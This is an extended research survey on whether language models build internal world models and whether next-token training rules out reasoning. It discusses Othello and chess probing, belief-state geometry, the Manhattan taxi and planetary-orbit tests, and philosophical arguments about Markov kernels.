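Recent work has repeated and extended the main result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested several language models and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their features to the board without supervision. *MetaOthello* (2026) trained transformers on games with different sets of rules. Edits based on a probe for one set of rules changed the predicted board under a second set almost as well as edits based on the second set's own probe. This suggests that one network can represent the board in much the same way under several sets of rules.

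Researchers have also made their tests stricter. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) includes an edited board only if its legal moves differ from those of the original board, because otherwise an edit that had no effect could pass.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, three of the original researchers, raised a more basic objection to their own method in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025). Ideally, an edit would change a set of activations that all information must pass through on its way to the output. The original edits changed several layers, but only at the position of the last move, so information from earlier moves could reach the output by other routes. The edits therefore don't strictly meet the paper's new definition of a world model. The researchers compare the activations to scratch paper on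 which successive layers build up the board while already using it, which would explain why editing several layers works better than editing one.

The findings don't carry over to every game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) found that the boards that probes recovered played no causal role in most of the chess models it tested.

### Belief states

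The moves of an Othello game determine the board, so a perfect observer can always be certain of the hidden state. In other processes, even a perfect observer can only assign a probability to each hidden state, given everything observed so far. A belief state is the list of these probabilities.

Suppose somebody out of sight tosses one of two coins. Coin A lands heads 90% of the time and coin B 20%. After each toss, there is a 10% chance that the person switches to the other coin. This is a hidden Markov process, which means the next hidden state depends only on the current one, and an observer sees only the outputs.

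Suppose the observer starts with a probability of 0.5 for each coin, and the first toss is heads. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it came from coin A is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.818

The person may now switch coins, so the probability that coin A produces the next toss is

0.818 × 0.9 + 0.182 × 0.1 = 0.755

The same two steps update the belief after every toss.

| Observed so far | Probability that the next coin is A | Probability of heads next |
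|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.500 | 0.55 |
| Heads | 0.755 | 0.73 |
| Heads, then tails | 0.322 | 0.43 |
| Tails, then heads | 0.509 | 0.56 |

The last two rows contain one head each but lead to different forecasts, so forecasting takes more than a count of heads. Knowing the belief is sufficient, because any two histories that lead to the same belief give every possible future the same probability. Although there are only two hidden states, the number of different beliefs can grow without limit as histories get longer.

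### Why perfect prediction requires tracking a state

Suppose some continuation is more likely after one history than after another. A continuation's probability is the product of its next-token probabilities, so at least one of these must differ between the two histories. A perfect predictor must therefore make different predictions for the two histories at some point, which it can do only if it still has access to information that distinguishes them.

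To reach the lowest possible log loss, a network must use everything in the past that helps predict the future. This is the central argument for the view that learning to predict data leads to a model of the process that produced it.

Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of physics, defines the states of a process by grouping its histories. Two histories belong to the same group if each continuation is as likely after one as after the other. In the three-bit example, with the bits in the order a, b, y and y = a XOR b, the histories 0 and 1 belong to different groups. The next bit is a fair coin toss after either of them, but y will equal that bit after 0 and be its opposite after 1. After two bits, 00 and 11 belong together because y must be 0, and 01 and 10 belong together because y must be 1.

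The argument constrains the network's predictions more than its activations. After the first bit, a recurrent network's memory must contain *a*, because the network can't access earlier inputs. A transformer can look back at *a* when it predicts *y*, so its activations don't have to store *a* in the meantime. A huge table with a row for every history would also predict perfectly without any internal part that corresponds to a state. For long sequences, no real network is large enough to contain such a table, which favors a more compact representation.

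Real networks never predict perfectly. A distinction between hidden states that matters only for rare continuations hardly affects the loss, so a network may ignore it and still predict very well. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether trained networks represent the states.

### The geometry of beliefs inside a transformer

In *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) looked for belief states in transformers they had trained on the outputs of hidden Markov processes. For a process with three hidden states, each belief consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so we can plot it as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents certainty about one state, and the centre represents equal probabilities. In the process they call Mess3, the beliefs that can occur form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller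 and smaller scales.

They recorded the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, and fitted a linear map from it to the triangle. The resulting points closely resembled the predicted fractal. This is a harder test than reading a yes-or-no answer with a probe, because the activations must also reflect small differences between beliefs. The match was closer when the loss was lower, as we would expect if the network needed the beliefs to predict. But the linear map is still a probe, so the match alone doesn't show that the network uses the beliefs.

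Several studies have built on this work. Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that transformers update beliefs in a restricted way that suits their design. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, trained small transformers on sequences that each came from one hidden source, such as a biased die or a table of transition probabilities. After a long sequence, the activations settled near a point specific to its source. After a short sequence, they lay near an average of these points, weighted by the probability of each source. For example, if the sequence gave one die a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, the activations would lie about 30% of the way from the first die's point to the second's.

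Yan and colleagues also tested networks on sources absent from training. Networks trained on enough different sources could often predict the new ones. To do this, they used activations that reflected statistics of the current sequence, in directions nearly perpendicular to those representing a mixture of familiar sources. So even when one set of beliefs can be read from a network, its predictions may not all depend on them.

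The geometry did not hold for strings of balanced brackets scattered among unrelated symbols, where no short summary of the past is enough to predict the next symbol. It did appear in a pretrained language model, whose activations shifted between personas as evidence accumulated in the text, much as a Bayesian probability would.

### Tracking evidence for a common cause

In *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (September 2026), Mohammadpour and Franke point out that earlier work on belief states tested networks on cases from their training data and didn't always edit the activations. They trained 45 transformers, each with 4,051 parameters, then tested them on cases outside the training data and edited their activations.

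The data consist of groups of three tokens. A "parent" variable is + or − with equal probability, and each of its two "children" independently copies that value with probability p. The three values appear as tokens in random order, so a token's position doesn't indicate its role. Each of the three contexts has its own six tokens and its own value of p (0.7, 0.8 or 0.9).

If the network sees the children first, it has to infer the parent from them. In terms of log-odds, each child counts for or against + by the same amount, ln(p/(1 − p)). For p = 0.8, this is 1.39:

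| Children seen so far | Log-odds that the parent is + | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 |
| One, with value + | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Two, both + | 2.77 | 0.94 |
| Two, one + and one − | 0 | 0.50 |

For each network, Mohammadpour and Franke held back part of one context. The network learned to predict that context's parent after one child but was never trained to predict it after both. To combine the two children correctly there, it had to transfer the method from the other contexts.

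The networks largely succeeded. Their divergence from the exact Bayesian answer was about ten times as large on the held-out cases as overall, but still far smaller than a random baseline's. They also ignored irrelevant information. Swapping the first two tokens hardly changed the prediction for the third. Once the parent was known, changing one child hardly affected the prediction for the other. Changing the parent shifted that prediction by 0.56 on average, close to the correct 0.60.

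The attention layer roughly averaged the two tokens it had received, whereas the textbook calculation adds up the evidence. The average of two + children is the same as a single +, so the main "belief" direction showed only whether the evidence pointed to +, to − or to neither. The strength of the belief came from the final layer normalisation. The overall size of the activations was smaller after two children, so dividing by it enlarged the part that carried the belief.

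This mechanism also explains the errors. In the held-out cases, the overall size shrank only 67% as much as in the others, so the log-odds fell short of the correct value. There are never more than two children, so the experiment doesn't test whether the method would work for three.

In the editing test, Mohammadpour and Franke added a multiple of the belief direction after one child and checked the predictions for the two missing tokens, the parent and the other child. By Bayes' rule, when p = 0.8, a network that gives the parent a 0.80 probability of being + should give the other child a probability of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The two predictions moved together approximately as the rule requires. This is good evidence that the networks use a common internal estimate of the parent, because a direction that only made one token more likely would not have had this effect.

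### The same state under different mechanisms

The networks' estimate of the parent doesn't identify it as the cause. Mohammadpour and Franke acknowledge that their data can't reveal the parent's exact causal role. The data would look the same if a fair coin set the first child, the parent copied that child with probability 0.8, and the second child copied the parent with probability 0.8. Every combination of values would still have the same probability, and the random order of the tokens would hide any difference in timing.

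| | Parent causes both children | Chain from first child to parent to second child |
|---|---|---|
| Observe that the first child is + | Parent is + in 80% of cases | Parent is + in 80% of cases |
| Set the first child to + | Parent is + in 50% of cases | Parent is + in 80% of cases |

A network trained on data from the chain would face exactly the same prediction problem and could end up with the same parameters. Editing its activations wouldn't help us identify the mechanism that produced the data. Such edits show what causes what inside the network, which Mohammadpour and Franke distinguish from the causes behind the data.

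The states that a perfect predictor must distinguish are groups of histories that give every future the same probabilities, so the observed distribution alone determines them. In the three-bit example, the groups are the same whether y was computed from a and b or a was computed from b and y. By the causal hierarchy theorem, such groups almost never determine what an intervention would do.

The true process can also contain hidden states that make no difference to the data. If both coins in the earlier example were fair, no sequence of tosses would reveal which one the person was using, so a perfect predictor would not need to represent the coin. Several descriptions of a state can also be equally good for prediction. The rules of Othello refer to black and white discs, whereas the network mainly encodes them as "mine" and "yours". Given whose turn it is, each description determines the other,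 so both give the same legal moves.

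## Does a model that predicts well also keep to the rules of its world?

A network may represent the state of a game and still break the game's rules when it picks a move. Researchers usually test this by giving the network many test histories and counting how often its most probable next step is legal. For Othello-GPT, it was legal 99.99% of the time. But a model can score almost as well without any information about the state.

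### Why next-step accuracy can mislead

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a variant of the game Connect-4. Two players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until every column is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose each column has room for 1,000 discs, and a model gives every column a probability of 1/7, whatever has happened so far. There are 1,001⁷ possible combinations of column heights, and in 1,000⁷ of them, or 99.3%, no column is full, so the model can't make an illegal move.

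Vafa and colleagues prove that if a model allows exactly the legal next steps after every possible history, it also allows exactly the legal sequences. But a model that is almost always right about the next step may still be badly wrong about the state, because many states allow the same next steps. In Connect Four, for example, a player can drop a disc into a column with three free places or into an empty one, and the legal moves differ only after three more discs have gone into the column.

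A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s suggests a better test. It covers systems with a finite number of states in which, for any two states, some continuation is legal from one but not the other, though it may be many steps long. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this. The compression test takes two histories that lead to the same state and checks whether the model allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes two histories that lead to different states and checks whether the model identifies the continuations that are legal after only one of them. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above 1%.

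The Connect-4 model that ignores the board gets a perfect score on the compression test because it treats all histories alike, but it identifies none of the continuations in the distinction test.

### The streets of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to transformers trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. Their map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave a starting point, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east". They trained one transformer on the shortest routes, one on the shortest routes after randomly changing the street lengths to imitate traffic, and one on random walks.

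| | Shortest routes | Shortest routes with traffic | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable next turn is legal | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Probe finds the current intersection | 91% | 92% | 99% |
| Compression test | 10% | 5% | 50% |
| Distinction test (continuations recognised) | 20% | 24% | 100% |
| Valid routes without detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% chance of a detour at each turn | 69% | 52% | 99% |
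| Valid routes, 10% chance | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance | 0% | 0% | 74% |

All three networks did very well by the usual measures. On new pairs of starting points and destinations, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. The researchers tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one from which the destination could still be reached. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, almost a third of the first network's routes became invalid.

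The researchers also drew the map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their algorithm used real streets wherever it could and added a new one only when a route took a turn that doesn't exist. On the resulting map, some streets passed over others, and some labelled "northwest" ran east. For comparison, the researchers inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate. The map from those routes looked much more like Manhattan, so the network's mistakes were not just random errors. But the routes for these maps ran between points chosen at random from the whole city, and about 20% were invalid, far more than in the ordinary test.

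The training data may explain the poor results of the two shortest-route networks. A perfect learner of shortest routes would give no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination. Detours also produce histories that never occur in the training data, so log loss does not reward correct predictions after them. These networks may have matched their training distribution closely, but that distribution contains little information about the rest of the city.

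This explanation doesn't apply to the random-walk network, so its 50% on the compression test is more informative. But the test is strict. A network fails on a pair of histories if it allows even one token in any of 30 sampled continuations after one history but not after the other. Suppose each continuation has 50 tokens and each token has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of such a disagreement. The chance of passing is then (1 − 1/2,000)^1,500, or 47%. A score of 50% could therefore come from rare, small inconsistencies as well as from a badly wrong map. When the researchers compared only the next turn, the same network scored 100%.

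Othello-GPT, trained on random legal games, passed both tests almost perfectly. A network trained on championship games scored 0% on compression and recognised 27% of the continuations in the distinction test. When random legal moves replaced 1% of this network's own, the share of games it completed without an illegal move fell from 100% to 66%. Good players avoid bad moves as well as illegal ones, so their games contain little evidence for telling the two apart.

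### From orbits to forces

A model that has learned how its world works should also find new questions about that world easy to learn. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this with planets. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the sun and each planet,

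F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it (continued its training on a new task) to predict the force on a planet. If the transformer already used masses and distances to predict orbits, a little fine-tuning should have been enough.

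The researchers gave the network the forces at 1% of the points on our solar system's orbits as examples, and it predicted the remaining forces poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems. To find the law behind its predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out distance, and another was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). As a check, they gave a simple predictor the true masses and positions and let it copy from the most similar examples. Symbolic regression on its predictions found Newton's law all five times.

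Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it uses a different law for each sample. That goes further than the evidence, because all five samples came from the same network and the same set of test orbits. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and if no short formula fits, small differences between samples can change which one it returns. The results do show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

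The researchers also fine-tuned the network on 100 small artificial tasks in which the right answer was a simple function of the masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned network often gave similar answers for systems in very different states, and different answers for systems in nearly the same state.

In Othello, fine-tuned networks tended to confuse boards that have the same legal moves. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to output the whole board, it often produced one with some squares wrong but exactly the right legal moves. Still, training on games helped with other questions about the board. A transformer already trained to predict moves learned to tell which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one trained from scratch.

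### Was the force test fair?

The force on a planet depends on the planet's mass, m₂, but its orbit hardly does. Dividing the force by m₂ gives an acceleration of G m₁ / r², which doesn't depend on m₂. In the main simulations the planets are light and don't affect each other, so planets with different masses can follow the same orbit, and no network could work out the force from the orbit alone.

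Vafa and colleagues partly solved this problem by giving the network the force at two points on every test orbit, from which it could in principle calculate the rest. In the test on our solar system, they scaled the forces on each orbit so that the masses no longer mattered, and the network still failed. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion. The fitted law was then F ∝ m₁e^(−r), which at least falls with distance but is still wrong, so the missing masses can't explain the whole failure.

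Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the format of the data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token. The network started with unrelated numbers for each token, so it had to learn from the data which intervals lie next to each other. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. The best linear estimate of a coordinate from its token had an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit turned into a blurred cloud. A network that represents distance so imprecisely can't calculate 1/r² accurately. In simpler experiments with sine waves, the network needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn the positions of twice as many intervals equally well.

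Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up when it predicted many steps ahead. They report that it then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. To get from Kepler to Newton, they also limited how far back the network could look. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

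r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a its acceleration. A network that sees only the last two positions can extrapolate a straight line from them, but it has to work out the acceleration to get the curve right. A network that sees a long stretch of the orbit can fit an ellipse and continue along it. According to Liu and colleagues, the networks with a short view developed an internal representation of the force.

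Their results suggest that the original failure came more from the set-up than from transformers in general. But the people who chose the short view already knew that Newton's law needs only the current position and velocity. Their simplified orbits also give every sun the same mass, so those data can't show whether a network would discover the role of the masses.

For a single planet around a heavy sun, Kepler's ellipses are exact and predict positions as well as Newton's forces, so using forces would not lower the log loss. The two descriptions differ only on other questions, such as how two large planets disturb each other's orbits.

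### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity designed a test that looks for cases where a model breaks the rules. They call a model sound if it chooses a legal continuation for every legal sequence that has one. A sound model doesn't have to be able to produce every legal sequence, which would be too much to expect from examples alone, given the results of Gold and of Kleinberg and Mullainathan. A single counterexample shows that a model is not sound. The test doesn't need an arbitrary threshold such as 1%, because only the chosen continuation matters.

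They trained 24 chess models with 86 million parameters each, using six collections of games and four training methods. Three collections contained random legal games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million), and three contained games played by people or chess programs. The first method was ordinary next-token prediction. The second trained the model to spread its probability evenly over the legal moves. The other two combined these methods with an extra output trained to predict the position of every piece.

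On new games from the same source, the models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time. Balogh and Jelasity then had each model play Black from 1,000 openings against a program that checks every legal move and plays the one after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table shows how often two models trained on next-token prediction broke a rule against this opponent and three others.

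| How White chose its moves | 10 million random games | 16 million human games |
|---|---|---|
| To provoke an illegal reply | 97% | about 39% |
| At random among legal moves | 67% | 11% |
| To make a probe's reading of the board wrong | 54% | about 6% |
| By the model's own preference, limited to legal moves | 17% | 29% |

None of the 24 models was sound. The provoking opponent succeeded in 97% to 100% of games against the 12 models trained on random games. Another 24 models with a newer design, LLaMA, gave similar results.

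These failures include both illegal moves and declaring the game over too early. When the model trained on 10 million random games also chose White's moves, it made an illegal move in 6% of games and wrongly ended 9%. The published breakdown doesn't account for the failures in another 2% of games. Against the provoking opponent, the same model made an illegal move in 45% of games and wrongly ended 50%.

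The model trained on human games seems much safer, but only in positions like those in its training data. When the games started with 20 random legal moves, the provoking opponent's success rate rose from about 39% to 67%, and after 60 random moves it reached 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that models trained on good games give most of their probability to a few strong moves, which keeps play close to the positions they were trained on. This fits the difference between the two Othello models.

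The length of the games also affects the results. No training game had more than 150 moves, and many models broke down suddenly when a game went past that point. When the model itself chose White's moves, games lasted 47 moves on average with the next-token model (trained on 10 million random games) and 126 with the model that learned to spread its probability evenly. Yet the second model failed in 90% of games and the first in 17%. A failure at move 151 is more a sign of unfamiliar length than of not knowing the rules of chess, so the failure rates alone could make the better method look worse.

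### Boards that a probe can read but the move ignores

Balogh and Jelasity also used linear probes to read the board from the last layer of each model. For the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the probe got 96% of squares right. If the model used this board to choose its moves, distorting it should have led to illegal moves. One opponent tried to distort it and did make the probe less accurate, but caused fewer failures than an opponent that played at random (54% against 67%).

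Only 14% of the illegal moves in those games would have been legal on the board that the probe recovered. In the other cases, the recovered board was accurate enough to rule out the move, and the model made it anyway. Training the model to report the board made the reported boards almost perfect, but the opponent trying to provoke illegal moves still succeeded in 98% of games.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the change in activations that would improve the predicted move with the change that would improve the recovered board. The two directions of change were almost perpendicular in every model. This is weaker evidence, because two random directions in a 768-dimensional space are also almost perpendicular.

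All of these tests concern the last layer, where the network must have its next token ready. An earlier layer could have used the board representation to find the legal moves, leaving a copy in the last layer that nothing uses. The successful Othello experiments edited activations in earlier layers, which Balogh and Jelasity did not do. Their results therefore show that the board representation in the last layer has little influence on the move, but one in an earlier layer might still influence it.

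### How much one illegal move shows

The failure rates count whole games, so a game with one illegal move is a failure no matter how many legal moves it contains. In ordinary test games, the model trained on 10 million random games chose a legal move 99.86% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would make at least one illegal move in about 7% of games with 50 replies, even if nobody tried to cause errors.

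Games against the provoking opponent lasted about 52 moves on average after the opening, half of them by the model. The model failed in 97% of these games, so about 3.8% of its replies broke a rule, or 1.7% without the false endings. These rates are 12 to 27 times its ordinary error rate, but more than 96% of its replies were still legal, even though the opponent had access to all its probabilities.

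The ordinary error rate is what matters to someone who wants a chess partner, and a simple program could filter out the few illegal moves. But a claim that the model has learned the rules of chess should be judged by the worst case, because the rules apply in every position. A program that implements them never makes an illegal move, whatever its opponent does. The worst case also matters when people have a reason to look for a system's weak points, or when nobody has written down the rules for a filter to use.

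Another reply is that the models are small and were trained on few games by current standards. More data did help. With ordinary next-token training, games against the provoking opponent lasted an average of 21 moves when the model was trained on 500,000 random games and 52 when it was trained on 10 million. But the opponent's success rate fell only from 99.6% to 97.2%. These experiments can't show how far the trend would continue in a much larger model.

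### Tests of large language models

Large language models are harder to test in this way, because researchers often can't see their probabilities and have to pay for every query. In the study of Manhattan, Vafa and colleagues also gave eight language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4, which is now several generations old, solved every puzzle that had enough clues. The researchers then gave it two sets of clues that allowed the same seating arrangements, and asked after each set whether five further statements were possible. All five answers matched in only 21% of cases. If the five answers were independent, this would mean agreement on about 73% of individual statements.

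In their study of orbits, Vafa and colleagues tested three reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the force at ten of them, and had to estimate the force at the other 440. Most of the estimates were poor. But the prompt didn't identify the numbers as forces, so a model could fail because it didn't recognise them. It could also fail by making mistakes in the hundreds of calculations required. Neither failure would show that the model lacked Newton's law, which appears in many texts.

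*Why We Need World Models for AGI* (Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues, 2026) introduces FLUX, a newly invented game defined entirely by written rules, so the models could not have seen it before. Language models that worked from the text won about 11% of their games, while agents trained on an explicit record of the game's state won about 79%. The language models' mistakes included invalid actions and losing track of the state, much like the failures in chess. But the agents had also practised the game and received its state in a convenient form, so we can't tell from the difference in wins how much of the language models' trouble came from tracking the state.

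## Does it follow from how language models are trained that they do not reason?

Tests can show where a language model goes wrong, but some researchers think we don't need them to decide whether it reasons. They think the answer follows from what the model computes and what its training rewards.

### From prediction to "inference"

Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, states this argument precisely enough to check. He summarizes the usual definitions of reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically to reach a conclusion. He complains that researchers now use the word for any text that sets out intermediate steps, whatever process produced it.

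Højer describes a language model as a Markov kernel, a map that assigns each input a probability distribution over outputs. The input is the context (the text so far, up to a maximum length), and the output is the next token. To generate longer text, the model adds a token to the context, drops the oldest one if the context is full, and applies the same map again.

Training fits this map to text by lowering the log loss, which contains no term for any law of logic. One such law is modus ponens, the rule that lets us conclude B from A and "if A, then B". Højer argues that if a model's answers obey modus ponens, that is because the training text mostly did. The model has learned a regularity that holds approximately, and nothing ensures that it will hold in the next case. He says that writing out intermediate steps doesn't change this, since the model only applies the same map to a longer context.

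Højer concludes that language models don't reason, because an approximate regularity isn't logical and systematic thinking. He prefers to call what they do inference, a term that in statistics means generalising from a sample and has no psychological overtones.

### Measuring how nearly a model keeps to logic

Højer proposes two measures. The first is for rewordings that leave the logic of a problem unchanged. Write κ(· | x) for the model's next-token distribution after the context x, and t(x) for a reworded version of x. The measure ε is the smallest number for which

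distance between κ(· | x) and κ(· | t(x)) ≤ ε

holds for every such rewording. The distance here is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

The second measure, δ, is for a rule of logic such as modus ponens. It is the smallest number for which

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ

holds whenever y follows from x by that rule. A model that always gave the valid conclusion a probability of 1 would have a δ of zero.

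Suppose a problem has only two possible answers, and rewording it changes the model's probabilities as follows.

| | Valid conclusion | Alternative | Shortfall from certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| New wording | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The distance between the two distributions is (0.07 + 0.07)/2 = 0.07. This problem alone therefore shows that ε is at least 0.07 and δ is at least 0.10.

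A test that took the more probable answer would miss the change, because that answer would be right both times. The change matters more if the model draws its answers at random over many steps. It would get 20 independent steps all right 54% of the time at the original probability and 12% of the time at the lower one.

A low ε alone means little, because a model that always gave both answers a probability of 1/2 would have an ε of zero and a δ of 0.5. A low δ is more informative, because if two distributions both give the same conclusion a probability of at least 1 − δ, the distance between them can't exceed δ. But we can measure ε without knowing the right answer.

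The definition of ε needs a correction, though. Replacing "Alice" with "Bob" throughout a problem leaves its logic unchanged, but a perfect reasoner's answer would change from "Alice" to "Bob", and the distance would be 1. We have to reverse the substitution in the answer before comparing. The measure δ has a similar weakness, since a model may give some probability to a different phrasing of the same conclusion. A fixed list of answers, as in the example, avoids this.

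Højer plans to study such measures in small transformers trained on artificial data with a known logical structure, but he hasn't reported any measurements yet.

### A proof checker is a Markov kernel too

Højer's description of language models is correct. In *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2024) show that it applies to any model that turns a context of limited length into a distribution over the next token, whatever happens inside the model. But the description is so general that it also covers systems that follow logic exactly.

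A program can read a proof of up to 1,000 characters, check each line against the rules of logic, and output "valid" or "invalid". For every input, it gives one of these words a probability of 1 and every other output a probability of 0. It is therefore a Markov kernel, and it follows logical rules without exception. The XOR rule is also a Markov kernel, because it maps each pair of bits a and b to a distribution that puts all its probability on one value of y.

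Repeatedly applying the same map doesn't rule out logical reasoning. Forward chaining, which solves every SimpleLogic problem, works by repeating one operation on its own output.

Zekri and colleagues illustrate their result with a tiny model trained on a sequence of 40 binary digits, in which the parity of the previous three digits determines the next one. The model's context holds at most three digits, so there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 possible contexts, and a 14-by-14 table describes all of the model's behavior. The table doesn't show whether the model computes parity or has stored a separate answer for each context. The training data don't settle this either. A sequence with this rule repeats after at most four digits (as in 00110011), so at most four of the eight three-digit contexts occur in it.

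For GPT-3, a language model from 2020, the table would have about 10^9632 non-zero entries, while the training text had about 5 × 10^11 tokens. Training can't have set these entries one by one, so the network must compute nearly all of them from something far more compact. This something could be a logical rule, a loose resemblance to earlier text, or a mixture of both.

Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for denying that a system has an ability merely because we can describe its workings in simpler terms. A piano is a collection of hammers striking strings, but it can still produce harmony. Likewise, describing brain activity as neurons firing doesn't show that brains can't think. Such an argument works only if someone also shows that a system of this kind can't have the ability.

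*LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) makes a related objection. When users ask a model for jokes or advice, only some next tokens will satisfy them, and next-token prediction alone does not clearly explain how the model meets such requests.

### What the training objective leaves open

Højer's argument also depends on inferring what a network computes from its training objective. Log loss scores a network's predictions, not how it computes them. For example, the network that learned modular addition by rotating angles had no term for rotation in its loss.

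Linguists have a similar dispute about grammar. In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) reply to critics who doubt that language models can tell us much about language. They reconstruct a common argument, which they call the "String Statistics Strawman". Its premises are that language is a system of rules that builds sentences from underlying structures, and that language models, like the much simpler Markov models of the 1950s, learn statistics from strings of words. Noam Chomsky argued in 1957 that such statistics can't capture grammar, so, according to this argument, language models can't capture it either.

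Futrell and Mahowald reject the conclusion because a system trained on strings may represent more than strings. Children learn language from sounds, but it doesn't follow that they can represent only patterns of sound. A system that uses probabilities can also have structure. For example, a probabilistic grammar builds sentences from nested phrases and assigns a probability to each way of building them.

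Futrell and Mahowald also cite evidence that the training objective influences which rule a network learns. To turn "The dog that is barking can swim" into a question, we have to move "can" to the front, although "is" comes first. McCoy and colleagues found in 2018 that recurrent networks trained to form questions learned a rule based on word order. According to Futrell and Mahowald, models in a 2025 study that were trained on the same data with a more realistic objective learned the rule based on sentence structure.

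So the objective matters, but we can't infer from its simplicity that the result will be shallow. The objective can also cause failures, and *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) traces one to next-token prediction itself rather than to the transformer architecture. The paper distinguishes training, in which the model always receives the correct previous tokens, from generation, in which the model continues its own output. Each can cause a different kind of planning failure.

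Rothschild distinguishes training, which slowly adjusts a network's parameters, from what the trained network does with a new problem. He considers training largely associationist, meaning that it strengthens or weakens associations in response to errors. But he argues that the result "is not itself associationist", since a trained model working through a problem looks much more like someone reasoning than like an animal undergoing conditioning. His evidence is mainly the models' behavior, so it counts against inferring simple abilities from simple training but doesn't identify the process that produces the behavior.

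Many recent models go through a further stage of training that rewards correct answers. Højer mentions this kind of reinforcement learning, but his argument treats the model as a predictor of likely text. A reward for correct answers favours the valid conclusion even where most writers would get it wrong. It doesn't specify how the model should reach that conclusion, and it covers only the problems used in training.

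### Logic without a guarantee

These objections don't refute Højer's claim that training doesn't guarantee logic, and an example strengthens it. Suppose that after certain premises, 10% of writers draw an invalid conclusion and the rest draw the valid one. If nothing else in the context distinguishes the two groups, a model that fits the text perfectly, and so minimizes log loss, will give the invalid conclusion a probability of 0.10. Its δ is then at least 0.10, and more text from the same source won't reduce it.

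Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, starts from much the same point as Højer but reaches a more cautious conclusion. He points out that someone who gives a bare language model a prompt such as "All humans are mortal and Socrates is human therefore" is asking it which words are likely to come next, given the statistics of human text, not instructing it to carry out a deduction.

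Shanahan doubts that simple chatbots have beliefs, because they can't check their words against the world. He finds it harder to say whether they reason, because logic doesn't depend on what the words refer to. For example, if all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, we can conclude that Gilfred is splonky without knowing what a squirgle is.

Shanahan thinks the main difficulty is trust. We can trust a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by fixed rules, because the steps of its computation mirror the steps of a valid argument. A language model might one day perform just as well, but its performance alone wouldn't give us the same reason to trust it. To trust it fully, we would have to examine the network's inner workings and find a mechanism that mirrors valid arguments. Alternatively, we could place the model inside a conventional algorithm with the right structure,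 much as Enström and colleagues did when they had a program apply the rules their network selected.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) says some readers misunderstood him to mean that language models can't have beliefs because they are just next-token predictors. He says he was asking when words such as "belief" are appropriate, and that he should have written that many tasks can be "cast as" next-token prediction, not "reduced to" it. In his view, "belief" becomes more appropriate as engineers add abilities to the bare model, such as taking in images, running code or controlling a robot.

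### Explanations that only look like reasoning

Reasoning includes abduction as well as deduction. In abduction, we infer a likely cause from its effect, such as rain from a wet lawn. In its stronger form, we compare several explanations and choose the best. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (Floridi, Morley and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models only appear to do this.

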